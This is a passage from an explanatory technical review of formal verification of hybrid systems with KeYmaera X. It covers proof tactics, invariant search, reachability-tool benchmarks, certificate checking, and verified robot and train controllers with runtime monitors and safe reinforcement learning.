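`dC` is a differential cut with K, `dW` is weakening, and `dI` proves K by comparing rates of change. The right side of K still changes at the rate −2bv. The left side now changes at −2bv − 2cv³ − 2c(A + b)(ε − t)v², which is never greater than −2bv, so K remains true.

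A single call of `dI` often applies hundreds of axioms. Even `solve` derives the solution from invariants, cuts and ghosts, whereas KeYmaera relied on its equation solver being correct.

Users can build proofs in a web browser instead of writing scripts. They click on a formula, choose a rule and see the new goals, and KeYmaera X turns their clicks into a tactic. They can also keep several attempts at the same goal side by side, for instance with different invariants. In *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, Mitsch and Platzer (2017) argue that users need such ways to intervene because undecidability prevents any automation from succeeding on every problem.

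### What runs unattended

Two more constructs turn the language into a search procedure. `e₁ | e₂` tries the second tactic if the first one fails, and `e*` repeats a tactic for as long as it applies. Fulton and colleagues give a simplified version of the prover's general search:

```
master = OnAll(prop | step | close | QE | loop | ODE)*
```

On every open goal, `master` first tries purely logical steps (`prop`) and then the axiom that matches the outermost program statement (`step`). `close` finishes obvious goals, which can avoid a slow call to `QE`. The last two tactics generate candidate invariants for loops and for differential equations.

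In current versions the search is called `auto`. In *ARCH-COMP23 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, Mitsch uses it to prove that a car never rolls backwards. The modeller writes `@invariant(v>=0)` next to the loop, and the whole proof script is `auto`. Fulton and colleagues recommend that the user supply the invariants as hints, let `master` reduce the problem to arithmetic, and step in again only if the arithmetic is too hard.

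### Searching for differential invariants

If KeYmaera X cannot prove a claim about motion directly, it calls a separate program, Pegasus, to look for an invariant. In principle, one could search by writing down a polynomial with unknown coefficients and using quantifier elimination to check whether some choice of coefficients makes it an invariant. Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, consider this simple method impractical because every coefficient becomes another variable. A general polynomial of degree 4 in four variables, for example, has 70 coefficients.

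Pegasus instead uses faster methods that each find only certain kinds of invariant:

| Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| First integrals | a quantity that never changes along the motion, like x² + y² on a circle |
| Darboux polynomials | a polynomial p whose rate of change is a multiple of p, so that its sign never changes |
| Barrier certificates | a polynomial p that is at most 0 at every start and positive in every unsafe state, and that the motion cannot raise above 0 |
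| Qualitative analysis | regions, separated by the signs of suitable polynomials, that the motion cannot leave |

For general nonlinear equations, Pegasus mainly runs these methods in a loop called *differential saturation*. It starts with the methods that need less computation and adds each invariant it finds to the evolution domain, as in a differential cut, so later methods have a smaller region to search. In one of Sogokon and colleagues' examples, Pegasus first finds the Darboux polynomial x₁ and restricts the search to x₁ > 0. Qualitative analysis then shows that x₂ > 0 remains true within that region, which would not follow without the first step. A barrier certificate of degree 2 completes the proof. No single barrier certificate could have described the resulting region, because it has sharp corners.

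Pegasus can suggest invariants that may be wrong, because KeYmaera X must prove each one from the axioms before accepting it. For instance, Pegasus searches for barrier certificates by numerical optimisation and then rounds the coefficients. One candidate looks convincing when plotted around the start, but a plot of a larger area shows that the motion can leave the supposed invariant, so KeYmaera X would not accept it.

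Sogokon and colleagues tested Pegasus on 150 problems from the literature, with between 2 and 16 variables. The combined strategy solved at least 100 of them, including 16 that no single method could solve. Seven of these 16 came from a group of 14 problems they had made by pairing unrelated smaller systems, where each half may need a different method. On a 2019 laptop, finding an invariant almost always took longer than checking it, although checking slowed as the number of variables grew.

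These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's own developers, and the problems are easier than a complete verification task. Each problem consists of a single stretch of motion, with no controller or loop, and 101 of the 150 have only two or three variables. For some systems, the developers also had to choose the initial and unsafe states. They would like a larger collection of problems that could show which strategies work best.

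### A parachute jump that needed help

Fulton and colleagues' main example, which predates Pegasus, is a skydiver who must land at a safe speed. The velocity v is negative because the diver is falling, and it follows v' = rv² − g, where g is gravity and r is the air resistance. Opening the parachute raises r to a larger value p, and the falling speed then approaches c = √(g/p). The diver decides at least every T seconds whether to open the parachute, and may keep it closed only if v − gT > −c.

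The person writing the proof first had to find the loop invariant. Its essential part is v > −c, which means that the diver always falls more slowly than c, a speed below the safe landing speed. This condition stays true for different reasons when the parachute is closed and when it is open.

With a closed parachute, air resistance can only slow the fall, so if v₀ is the velocity at the last decision, v is at least v₀ − gt after t seconds. The script adds this fact with a cut, followed by two more cuts:

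```
v  ≥  v₀ − gt  ≥  v₀ − gT  >  −c
```

With an open parachute, a diver who starts out slower than c keeps speeding up towards c without reaching it. The equation for this motion behaves like the earlier x' = −x and also needs a ghost. The proof adds a variable y with y' = −½p(v − c)y, which keeps y²(v + c) equal to 1, so v + c stays positive. Fulton and colleagues wrote this ghost by hand to show how it works, but the `ODE` tactic can also construct it.

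After the cuts for the closed parachute, the only remaining task was to conclude v > −c from the chain of inequalities. This is obvious to a human reader, but quantifier elimination needed at least 15 minutes on a 32-core computer.

### Why real arithmetic gets stuck

The logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm in 1948 that decides every statement of real arithmetic, so in theory this part of a proof requires no human help. In practice, algorithms for this problem can take far too long, because their worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If a problem with n variables took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, adding one variable would square the number of steps, from about 4.3 billion with five variables to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with six. Many formulas are much easier than the worst case, but it is hard to predict which ones.

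For the skydiver, Fulton and colleagues first proved a simpler fact:

```
∀a ∀b ∀c ∀d  (a ≥ b ∧ b ≥ c ∧ c > d  →  a > d)
```

They then substituted the four expressions from the chain for a, b, c and d. The general statement contains no products or square roots, so the solver doesn't have to analyse expressions that are irrelevant to the argument.

The car's accelerating case shows other ways to help the solver. It has seven variables: A, b, ε, m, x, v and the duration r. Since m and x occur only as m − x, a user can abbreviate this distance as d and save one variable. The user can also *hide* assumptions that the proof does not need, such as the inequality in J, which the test S already implies. Hiding an assumption is always sound, but hiding too much can make a goal unprovable. Another option is to split a goal. For example, `boxAnd` splits J into two halves, to be proved separately, before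 the prover reaches the arithmetic.

All of these steps require someone to understand why the inequality is true. They don't change what the theorem states, but without them the proof may never finish.

### Trusting the solver's answer

KeYmaera X normally accepts arithmetic results from Mathematica or Z3 without a proof, so the correctness of its theorems depends on that software too. According to the release notes of the older KeYmaera, its developers corrected "a soundness issue" in quantifier elimination in March 2014 that arose with certain settings for an external solver. The small kernel of KeYmaera X would not by itself detect a wrong answer of this kind.

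KeYmaera X limits the risk from solver errors by using arithmetic only at the ends of a proof's branches and by storing each arithmetic fact as a separate lemma. A user can check these lemmas with a second solver. If two independently written solvers agree, an error is less likely but still possible.

A better solution is for the solver to supply evidence that a simple program can check. The car's claim that J implies x ≤ m has evidence of this kind. Suppose the claim were false, so that x − m is positive, and consider this expression:

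```
v² + 2b(x − m)
```

The expression is the sum of a square and a product of positive numbers, so it must be positive. But J contains v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means the expression is at most 0, a contradiction. The expression is called a *witness*. Finding a witness can be difficult, but confirming the contradiction only requires rearranging terms and comparing signs.

KeYmaera X can check such witnesses for statements in which every variable is universally quantified. This covers the arithmetic needed to check differential invariants, so in theory those proofs need no trusted solver. However, Sogokon and colleagues report that generating witnesses is only about as fast as second-rate quantifier elimination, and they list efficient, fully checked arithmetic as future work.

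### Goals that some run must reach

Most of this automation is for box formulas. Li, Kubelka and colleagues (2026) use KeYmaera X to answer questions about industrial equipment. They report in *RDFdL* that it supports safety properties well but not liveness properties in diamond form. To prove that an oven can get from one temperature range to another, they rewrote the question as a box formula. Such a translation needs care because a box formula is also true if the program has no runs.

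Their description is a little too harsh. KeYmaera X implements Tan and Platzer's proof rules for liveness as tactics, and LS-Lab (2020), the developers' research group, made them available from a menu in version 4.9.1. But a person still has to supply more than for a safety proof. They have to choose a quantity that measures progress and, for a nonlinear differential equation, may have to find a bound showing that the solution lasts long enough. A loop in a diamond modality needs its own measure of progress.

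The user may also have to choose a value to prove an existence claim. The car's liveness formula, `∀p ∃m ⟨car⟩ x ≥ p`, means that for every position p, there is a stop line m that lets the car get past p. Quantifier elimination cannot find m while the formula still contains a program, so the user would normally choose an m far enough beyond p for the car to pass p before it has to brake.

The KeYmaera X website lists the main features of version 5 as user-defined functions, a rewritten parser and faster tactics, and those of version 5.1 as better usability and compatibility. The most recent release appears to be 5.1.2 (LS-Lab, 2025), which fixes two errors, one in locating newer versions of Mathematica and one in proving the same lemma repeatedly from the command line.

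## How does proof compare with automated reachability analysis?

Proofs in KeYmaera X often need human help, while reachability tools run unattended. For a few very simple kinds of hybrid system, an algorithm can decide every reachability question exactly. For most models of physical machines, the tools compute approximations that are meant to be conservative.

### Systems that an algorithm can decide

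A *timed automaton* is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, and a jump may compare a clock with a whole number or reset it to zero. A level crossing whose barrier must be down within 10 seconds of a train passing a sensor can be modelled this way. Although the clocks can take infinitely many values, two states in the same mode allow the same sequences of jumps if their clocks agree in their whole-number parts and in the order in which they will reach the next whole number. That leaves finitely many cases, so a computer can search them all.

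*Rectangular automata* also allow variables whose rate of change lies anywhere in a fixed range, such as a water level that rises by 1 to 2 centimetres per second. Such an automaton is *initialized* if a variable gets a new value whenever a jump changes the range of its rate. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. Their method replaces the water level with two variables, one for the slowest possible rise and one for the fastest, and rescales both so that they become clocks.

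They also showed that reachability becomes undecidable if a timed automaton has even one stopwatch, a variable that can pause and later continue from the same value. The automaton can then store a whole number n as a clock value such as 1/2ⁿ, halving it to count up and doubling it to count down. This lets it simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes.

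The car from the earlier sections is outside both decidable classes even when it is only braking, because its position changes at a rate that depends on another variable. Abou El Wafa and Platzer write that reachability is decidable only for the most restrictive classes of hybrid systems.

### Carrying a set forward in time

For other systems, most tools follow a whole set of states through time instead of a single state:

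1. Start with a set that contains all permitted starting states.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the motion can pass through during the next short time step, and check whether it overlaps the unsafe region.
3. Compute a set for the end of the step, and start the next step from there.
4. If a set meets the condition for a jump, cut out the part that can jump, apply the jump, and follow the result as a further set.

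The resulting chain of sets is called a *flowpipe*. If the sets contain every reachable state and none overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the time limit.

The simplest sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, but their error can grow with each step, which is called the *wrapping effect*. Take the circular motion x' = y, y' = −x and a square of starting states with sides parallel to the axes. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the tool continues from this box, the next eighth of a turn enlarges it by the same factor. After a full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long as the original square. Shorter steps make this worse, and with steps of one degree the factor is about 480.

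*Zonotopes* avoid it for linear motion. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₚ, its generators, and contains all points

```
c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ      with every λᵢ between −1 and 1
```

The tool rotates or stretches a zonotope by rotating or stretching c and the generators, so nothing needs wrapping. For nonlinear equations, it uses a linear approximation, bounds the error and adds that bound as further generators. The list of generators grows with every step. When it gets too long, the tool merges generators, which brings back some of the wrapping.

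A *Taylor model* is a polynomial with an error interval. The polynomial approximates the state as a function of the starting state and time, so it can describe curved sets and relate each starting state to the states it leads to. The interval bounds the difference between the polynomial and the true solution.

*δ-complete solvers* such as dReal check a formula instead of building a flowpipe. A tool first translates "the system reaches an unsafe state within k jumps and T seconds" into one large formula, in which the differential equations relate the values at the beginning and end of each stretch of motion. The solver starts with a box of possible values for all the variables, discards the parts that interval arithmetic rules out, cuts the rest in half and repeats. If nothing remains, no unsafe state is reachable within these limits, and this answer is exact. If a box remains on which the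 formula is true up to the tolerance δ, the solver raises an alarm, which may be false.

### What the tools achieve

Tool developers compare their programs every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without a ranking. (Theorem provers also have a category of their own there.) The results for nonlinear systems are in Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. CORA, which mainly uses zonotopes, JuliaReach and Ariadne, which use Taylor models, and DynIbex, which uses verified versions of standard numerical methods, all compute flowpipes. Their run times in seconds were:

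| Problem | Variables | Time limit in the model | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path in traffic | 10 | length of the plan | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Robertson's chemical reaction, hardest case | 3 | 40 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Two coupled van der Pol oscillators | 5 | 7 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model, largest starting set | 7 | 20 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
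| Predators and prey | 2 | 3.64 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 200 minutes | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 fixed by algebraic equations | 5 | – | 299 | – | – |

The times are not always for exactly the same task. In the traffic problem, for example, JuliaReach treated the disturbances as unknown constants because it doesn't support disturbances that vary over time.

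Linear systems can be far larger. In the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), CORA verified a 125,000-variable model of heat spreading through a block in about 20 minutes. Neither of the two participating tools solved the version with a million variables. CORA took 26.7 seconds on a randomly generated system with 5,000 variables, which its developers had not seen before.

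### The same problems in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X took part in the nonlinear competition too, and its results are uneven. In Robertson's reaction, three substances with concentrations x, y and z turn into each other:

```
x' = −αx + βyz       y' = αx − βyz − γy²       z' = γy²
```

The task was to show that the computed range for the sum of the concentrations, x + y + z, is narrower than 0.00001 after 40 time units. This is difficult for numerical tools because they must take tiny steps when β and γ are very large. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps in the hardest case. But the right-hand sides of the three differential equations add up to zero, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds, for all values of α, β and γ and for unlimited time. The task suited this method, though, and the proof covers only the sum, while the numerical tools' flowpipes also enclose each concentration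 separately.

In the predator-prey model, KeYmaera X proved that a combination of the two populations stays constant from any positive starting values. The competition also asked how often the motion crosses a given circle, but this required arithmetic that was too hard for the solvers KeYmaera X relies on.

The oscillators and the enzyme model have no such shortcut. KeYmaera X certified a Taylor model for only the first 0.1 time units, out of 7 and 20 respectively, and the oscillator model was simplified. Even these limited proofs took 54 million steps for the oscillators and 23 million for the enzyme model. KeYmaera X had no proof for the spacecraft. According to its entry for the power grid, the number of variables makes the arithmetic challenging, and people would probably have to do parts of it by hand. The traffic problem failed because of a bug from moving the program to a new version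 of its programming language.

### What each method covers

The car's theorem in dL contains symbols where a reachability tool needs numbers or ranges. The tool can treat an unknown parameter as an extra variable that never changes. In the oscillator problem, the coupling strength is one such variable, with a value anywhere between 1 and 3. The extra variable makes the reachable set harder to track, and because of it CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces.

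The size of the starting set matters for the same reason. In the enzyme model, each variable may start within W of a given value. When Geretti and colleagues increased W from 0.01 to 0.1, the run time of DynIbex rose from 12 seconds to half an hour, and its final range for one concentration widened from 0.01 to 2.07. JuliaReach took about a second in both cases. A proof in dL can start from an unbounded set, such as all positive populations.

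Automatic methods can cover unlimited time, although an ordinary flowpipe ends at its time limit. PRoTECT, another tool in the competition, searches for barrier certificates, which Pegasus also uses. In 4.4 seconds, PRoTECT found a certificate for the enzyme model that covers unlimited time. The certificate it found for the oscillators is valid only up to a small numerical tolerance.

Reachability tools are clearly ahead on systems with many variables. Nobody has published a hand-built dL proof for most of the larger systems in these competitions, and the power grid shows why. The tools also need less help from people, though perhaps not as little as the run times suggest. CORA's developers split the starting set for the oscillators and also added two artificial jump conditions by hand to keep the computed set from growing enormously. Althoff and colleagues acknowledge that developers often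 tune their tools to the known problems, which most users lack the knowledge and time to do. They consider the random systems the best test of what an ordinary user can expect. CORA solved these systems at all six sizes, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100 variables.

A flowpipe that overlaps the unsafe region may be a false alarm, so the user has to refine it or look for a real counterexample. The spacecraft problem originally had a speed limit of 0.05 metres per second, but a counterexample showed that the spacecraft cannot stay within it, so the limit was raised to 0.055. An analysis can also fail without giving a result to interpret. Ariadne failed on the spacecraft problem because the many possible moments for aborting the approach produced too many separate sets.

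A failed dL proof leaves a formula over the model's parameters, which can suggest how to fix the problem, as it did for the car's test S.

### Turning a computed enclosure into a proof

Reachability tools are large numerical programs optimised for speed. Proving such a program correct would take a lot of work, and every change would require new proofs. Developers of SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, had the same problem. Their solvers now output a proof whenever they report that no solution exists, and a small separate program checks it. Qian and Platzer apply this idea to Taylor models.

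Their worked example is the equation x' = x², with starting values z between 1 and 5/4 and a duration of 1/8. The proposed Taylor model is

```
r(z, t) = z + z²t      with the error interval [−1/8, 1/8]
```

The test uses the equation in integrated form. A solution that starts at z has at time t the value z plus the integral of x² from 0 to t. Suppose we put some function f = r + e into this integral, where the error e stays between −1/8 and 1/8. Since r lies between 1 and 3/2 throughout, we get:

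```
f²  =  r² + 2re + e²
2re   lies in  [−3/8, 3/8]
e²    lies in  [0, 1/64]
f² − r²   lies in  [−3/8, 25/64]
```

The integral of r² is a polynomial that we can compute exactly. So the new function, z plus the integral of f², differs from r by

```
z³t² + z⁴t³/3  +  (t times some number in [−3/8, 25/64])
```

For all permitted z and t, this lies between −3/64 and 21/256, or about −0.047 and 0.082. So the operation maps every function in the proposed band to a function strictly inside it. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, the band therefore contains a function that the operation leaves unchanged, and that function is the solution. At the end of the step, the narrower error interval puts x between about 1.08 and 1.53. The exact solution, z/(1 − zt), ranges from about 1.14 to 1.48.

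As a dL formula, the claim is:

```
x = z ∧ 1 ≤ z ≤ 5/4 ∧ t = 0
   →  [x' = x², t' = 1 & t ≤ 1/8]  −1/8 ≤ x − (z + z²t) ≤ 1/8
```

dL has no axiom for Schauder's theorem. Its place is taken by a rule that allows the proof to assume that x is inside the band or on its edge, as long as the proof then shows that x is strictly inside. Unlike the rule for differential invariants, this one can safely let the proof assume the claim, since a motion on its way out would first have to touch the edge, where the proof has just shown that it never is.

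With this assumption, the same calculation as above shows that x² − r² lies in [−3/8, 25/64]. This difference is the rate at which x moves away from the sum of z and the integral of r². Comparing rates of change therefore bounds the distance between x and that sum by t times the interval, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

The example is one case of Qian and Platzer's theorem that dL's standard axioms can prove every enclosure that passes the test with a positive margin. The theorem also covers Taylor models in transformed coordinates, which practical tools use to get tighter enclosures. It applies to chains of any number of steps, provided each step ends inside the starting set of the next. Requiring a margin is no real restriction, because tools already leave one by rounding outwards. The theorem does not cover correct enclosures that fail the test.

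### Checking the tools' answers

Qian and Platzer built two checkers. The first runs through KeYmaera X's kernel and could not finish one time step for most problems. For Robertson's reaction, it completed 10 of 10,001 steps in almost eight minutes, mainly because KeYmaera X has no fast method for arithmetic with concrete numbers. The second is a program written in Lean 4, a general-purpose proof assistant. Qian and Platzer proved once, in Lean, that whatever this program accepts is a valid dL formula, so now they only have to run it. This is much faster, but the user also has to trust Lean's compiler. An AI system, GPT Astra, helped write both checkers, which should matter little for the Lean checker because Lean checked the proof that the program is correct.

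They took ten problems with polynomial equations from the competition's past decade and extracted 17 certificates from Ariadne, JuliaReach and Flow\*. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two tools. The smallest accepted certificate has 372 steps and took 16 seconds to check. The largest has 134,888 steps, fills 767 megabytes and took about half an hour.

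An enclosure can be correct even if its certificate is rejected. In eight of the nine cases, the first step failed the test, so the tool's justification for its enclosure was invalid. But Lean confirmed from an Ariadne certificate that the problem in each of the nine cases was safe, so the verdicts were right.

The rejections did lead Qian and Platzer to real errors, which appear even with the equation x' = x². Starting from x = 1, the exact value at time 1/8 is 8/7. The solver that JuliaReach uses gave an upper bound that is too low by about 0.0000018. Flow\* made a smaller error of the same kind on a slightly different starting set, and when they gave it a matching safety condition, it reported a system as safe that violates the condition. Errors this small would rarely matter on a road, but these tools are meant to guarantee their results, and their output didn't warn the user that the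 guarantee had failed.

### From zonotopes to control envelopes

A checked flowpipe still covers only a limited time. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues describe how to prove safety for unlimited time when a system's controller acts at regular intervals. They look for a set S of states and a *control envelope*, which describes the control choices permitted in each state. From any state in S, every permitted choice must bring the system back to S one interval later. The system may leave S in between, but it must stay in the safe region. By induction, the system is then safe forever. S serves as a loop invariant, and Hellwig and colleagues derive a dL rule that reduces the safety of the whole loop to two claims about a single interval of motion.

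A numerical tool proposes S and the envelope as a zonotope. KeYmaera X encloses the motion during one interval in a Taylor model, and further derived rules turn this into a second zonotope. The proof must then show that the second zonotope lies inside the first. With ten to twenty generators, quantifier elimination is impractical, but an easily checked witness can establish the containment. It expresses each generator of the inner zonotope, and the distance between the two centres, as a combination of the outer generators, with coefficients small enough in total. In one dimension, for example, the interval from −1 to 3 has centre 1 and generator 2, and the interval from −4 to 4 has centre 0 and generator 4. The inner generator is 1/2 of the outer one, the distance between the centres is 1/4 of it, and 1/2 + 1/4 is at most 1, so the first interval lies inside the second. For larger zonotopes,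 ordinary floating-point software can find the coefficients quickly, and the rule tolerates small rounding errors.

Hellwig and colleagues try the method on a point mass pushed by a force and on a jet engine with a cubic equation, both with two state variables and one control. KeYmaera X proved the Taylor models, but they checked the containment of the zonotopes only by looking at a plot, though they point out that their rule would provide a formal proof. Another gap is that the Taylor model for the point mass can describe only the motion without disturbances. Disturbances may change the acceleration by up to 0.1 metres per second squared, but the proved error bound on the velocity grows by only a millionth of a metre per second every second.

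## What has been proved, and does the proof hold for the real machine?

Researchers have used dL to prove properties of aircraft collision avoidance, chemical processes, ground robots and freight trains. The robot and train models extend the car model from the earlier sections. The robot model adds moving obstacles, and the train model adds brakes that take time to work.

### Robots among moving obstacles

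*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that drives forwards along circular arcs. The model describes the robot and an obstacle with up to fourteen numbers, and leaves five parameters as symbols, such as the braking power b and the obstacle's top speed V. It stores the robot's direction as a pair (c, s) that follows c' = −ωs, s' = ωc, where ω is the turning rate. This keeps the arithmetic polynomial, whereas an angle would bring in sines and cosines. The model can pick any point as the obstacle's position, so one obstacle in the formula stands for any number of obstacles.

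If only the robot moves, it may accelerate under this condition:

```
distance  >  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)
```

This is the car's test S divided by 2b, with a strict inequality. With moving obstacles, no controller can rule out every collision, because something may run into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore had to define which collisions are the robot's fault:

| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
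|---|---|---|
| Static | it never touches an obstacle | they never move |
| Passive | it never touches an obstacle while driving | they move at speed V at most |
| Passive friendly | it also stops where obstacles still have room to avoid it | they also have a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation | it avoids the obstacles it can see and could stop within the area it sees | they move at speed V at most |

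For passive safety, the required distance grows by V(ε + (v + Aε)/b), which is how far an obstacle can travel during one control cycle and the robot's braking afterwards. With 1.25 metres of clearance, as in a corridor, a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds may drive at up to 1.48 m/s past stationary obstacles, but only 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s. With the 25 centimetres of a doorway, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s.

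Friendly safety needs a diamond formula inside the safety claim, because once the robot has stopped, the obstacle must have at least one way to stop before contact. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot can get past an intersection if the crossing obstacle never drops below some minimum speed.

They report that 85 percent of the proof steps were automatic. People supplied the loop and differential invariants, and most of the other manual steps simplified arithmetic. This percentage is hard to convert into working time, because finding one invariant may take longer than doing hundreds of arithmetic steps.

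### Freight trains with slow brakes

A freight train's air brakes respond to a change of pressure that travels along the train, so a longer train takes longer to reach full braking force. *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, by Mitsch, Gario and colleagues in collaboration with Siemens, verifies two models of this delay. In the simpler model, the brakes do nothing until they reach full force, while in the other the force builds up steadily.

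Suppose a train travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 0.5 m/s² and takes 10 seconds to reach full braking force. Its stopping distance is 600 metres in the simple model and about 498 metres in the gradual one. The simple model is safe but stops this train about 100 metres early. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tolerates stopping up to 1,000 feet (305 metres) short at speeds above 30 miles per hour, and up to 500 feet (152 metres) short at lower speeds. It is far stricter about overshooting, and requires trains to stay within the permitted track with a probability of 99.9995 percent.

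Both models assume flat track and leave out air resistance and friction. Resistance and friction only help the train stop, so omitting them is harmless, but omitting slopes is not. On a 1 percent downhill slope, gravity cancels about a fifth of the same train's braking, and the braking distance at full force rises from 400 metres to almost 500.

*Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) gives a proof that includes all the forces in the FRA's model: the engine, air brakes, slope, curves and resistance. To cover tracks that haven't been specified yet, the proof treats slope and curvature as unknown functions of the train's position, with known bounds. A railway can then substitute its own track data without a new proof.

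The controller lets the train drive freely only if the remaining track is longer than an estimate of its stopping distance. The exact distance involves trigonometric functions, so Kabra and colleagues use polynomials that provably never underestimate it. They began with a cautious estimate, then improved it to account for slope and curves, air brakes, and resistance, proving each version safe. According to *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), the train stayed within its limit in every scenario the developers checked. An outline slide in Kabra's *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (2023) labels what appears to be this study "Human Effort Intensive" but doesn't give the number of hours.

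### One check per control cycle

The software on a real train or robot usually differs from the controller in the proof and is often much more complicated. *ModelPlex*, a method built into KeYmaera X, connects the two by turning a proved model into a *runtime monitor*, a small check that runs while the machine operates.

In the car's model, let a⁺ be the acceleration that the real controller has just chosen, and let t⁺, x⁺ and v⁺ be the other values after its decision. The monitor has to determine whether the controller in the model could have made the same decision. In dL, this is a diamond formula:

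```
⟨((?S; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)
```

KeYmaera X removes the program with the usual axioms. In a diamond, a choice becomes "or" and a test becomes "and", which leaves plain arithmetic:

```
t⁺ = 0 ∧ x⁺ = x ∧ v⁺ = v ∧
( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)) )
```

Besides satisfying S, the controller must reset the clock and leave the position and velocity unchanged. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same check for a train. If the controller selects acceleration and the inequality fails, the system overrides it and brakes.

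With the usual numbers (A = 2, b = 5, ε = 0.5), suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from the line, and the controller commands acceleration. The monitor allows it because 60 metres is more than the required 54.35. Half a second later the car is at 21 metres per second with 49.75 metres left, and the controller commands acceleration again. This now requires 59.15 metres, so the system brakes instead, and the car stops 5.65 metres before the line. The safety proof would still apply if the controller were a neural network or full of bugs, because only commands the model permits reach the engine.

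This *controller monitor* does not check the physics, but ModelPlex can also generate a *model monitor*, which checks whether the model's motion could lead from one measurement to the next. For the car, the velocity must have changed by exactly a times the elapsed time, and that time must be at most ε. Real measurements would not satisfy an equation exactly, so a usable model has to allow for errors. For example, Mitsch and colleagues add the largest possible error in the robot's measured position to the required clearance.

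### From the formula to machine code

A programmer can still make mistakes when copying the monitor into the machine's software. Computers also round numbers, whereas the proof uses exact real arithmetic. VeriPhy, a chain of verified tools, addresses both problems. It takes the monitor from ModelPlex and replaces each real number with an interval of machine integers that is certain to contain it. CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, then produces the machine code. If rounding leaves it unclear whether the inequality in S holds, the program treats the test as failed and uses the fallback, which for the car is braking.

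As before, the real brakes must be at least as strong as b, or the fallback fails. The real cycle must be no longer than ε, and the sensors' errors must stay within the model's bounds. Only measurements can establish these facts. Similarly, *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC 14 03* (Lauby, 2020), which the FRA issued to its staff, allows laboratory modelling to replace live braking tests only if someone has demonstrated that the brake model is accurate.

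### When the model leaves out what goes wrong

Critics of formal verification can object that accidents tend to come from things the model leaves out, and the history of the train proofs supports them. Kabra and colleagues write that each earlier proof about train motion ignored at least two of slope, curvature, resistance and air brake delay, and that ignoring slope or brake delay can make an otherwise verified controller unsafe.

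Monitoring is a partial answer. It lets the machine detect that its surroundings no longer match the model and switch to a fail-safe action such as stopping, but the detection may come too late. On the earlier wet road, the brakes provide 4 m/s² instead of 5. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 54.35 metres from the line, the controller monitor lets it accelerate for one cycle, to 21 m/s. The car then brakes. After half a second, its measured speed is 19 m/s instead of the predicted 18.5, so the model monitor raises an alarm. By then the car needs about 45 metres to stop and has only 34.1, so it crosses the line at roughly 9 m/s.

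The car would have stopped in time if it had tested its brakes earlier or if the engineers had set b to 4 from the start. An alarm is therefore useful only if the fallback is still safe when the alarm goes off. The original proof does not guarantee this, because the real system no longer fits the model. The monitor also compares only quantities that appear in the model, so it may not raise an alarm if the sensors miss a pedestrian.

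### Learning when the model may be wrong

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. With *shielding*, a monitor blocks actions outside limits proved safe, even during training, and the program can optimise comfort or energy use within those limits. The safety proof applies to the real machine only if the model is right.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, weaken this requirement by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The program may take only actions that are safe in all of them. After each action it discards the models that don't match what happened, which makes more actions available. Suppose a car's braking power is either 4 or 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car may at first accelerate only if it is at least 65.4 metres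 from the line. Once half a second of braking has reduced its speed by 2.5 metres per second, the program can rule out the lower value, and 54.35 metres are then enough to accelerate at 20 metres per second.

Fulton and Platzer produced the candidate models with programs that change a model and its proof script together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations and a matching margin to the controller. They prove that the learner stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate and a permitted action is always available. If all the candidates are wrong, the theorem does not apply. The algorithm could then discard every model and then permit every action, because every action is trivially safe in all remaining models when none remain.

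Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and whose accelerator and brakes are stronger or weaker than expected by an unknown factor. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204. This result agrees with the theorem but is little evidence of how the method would perform on real roads, since the simulation satisfied the theorem's main assumption. They had also translated the monitors into Python by hand.

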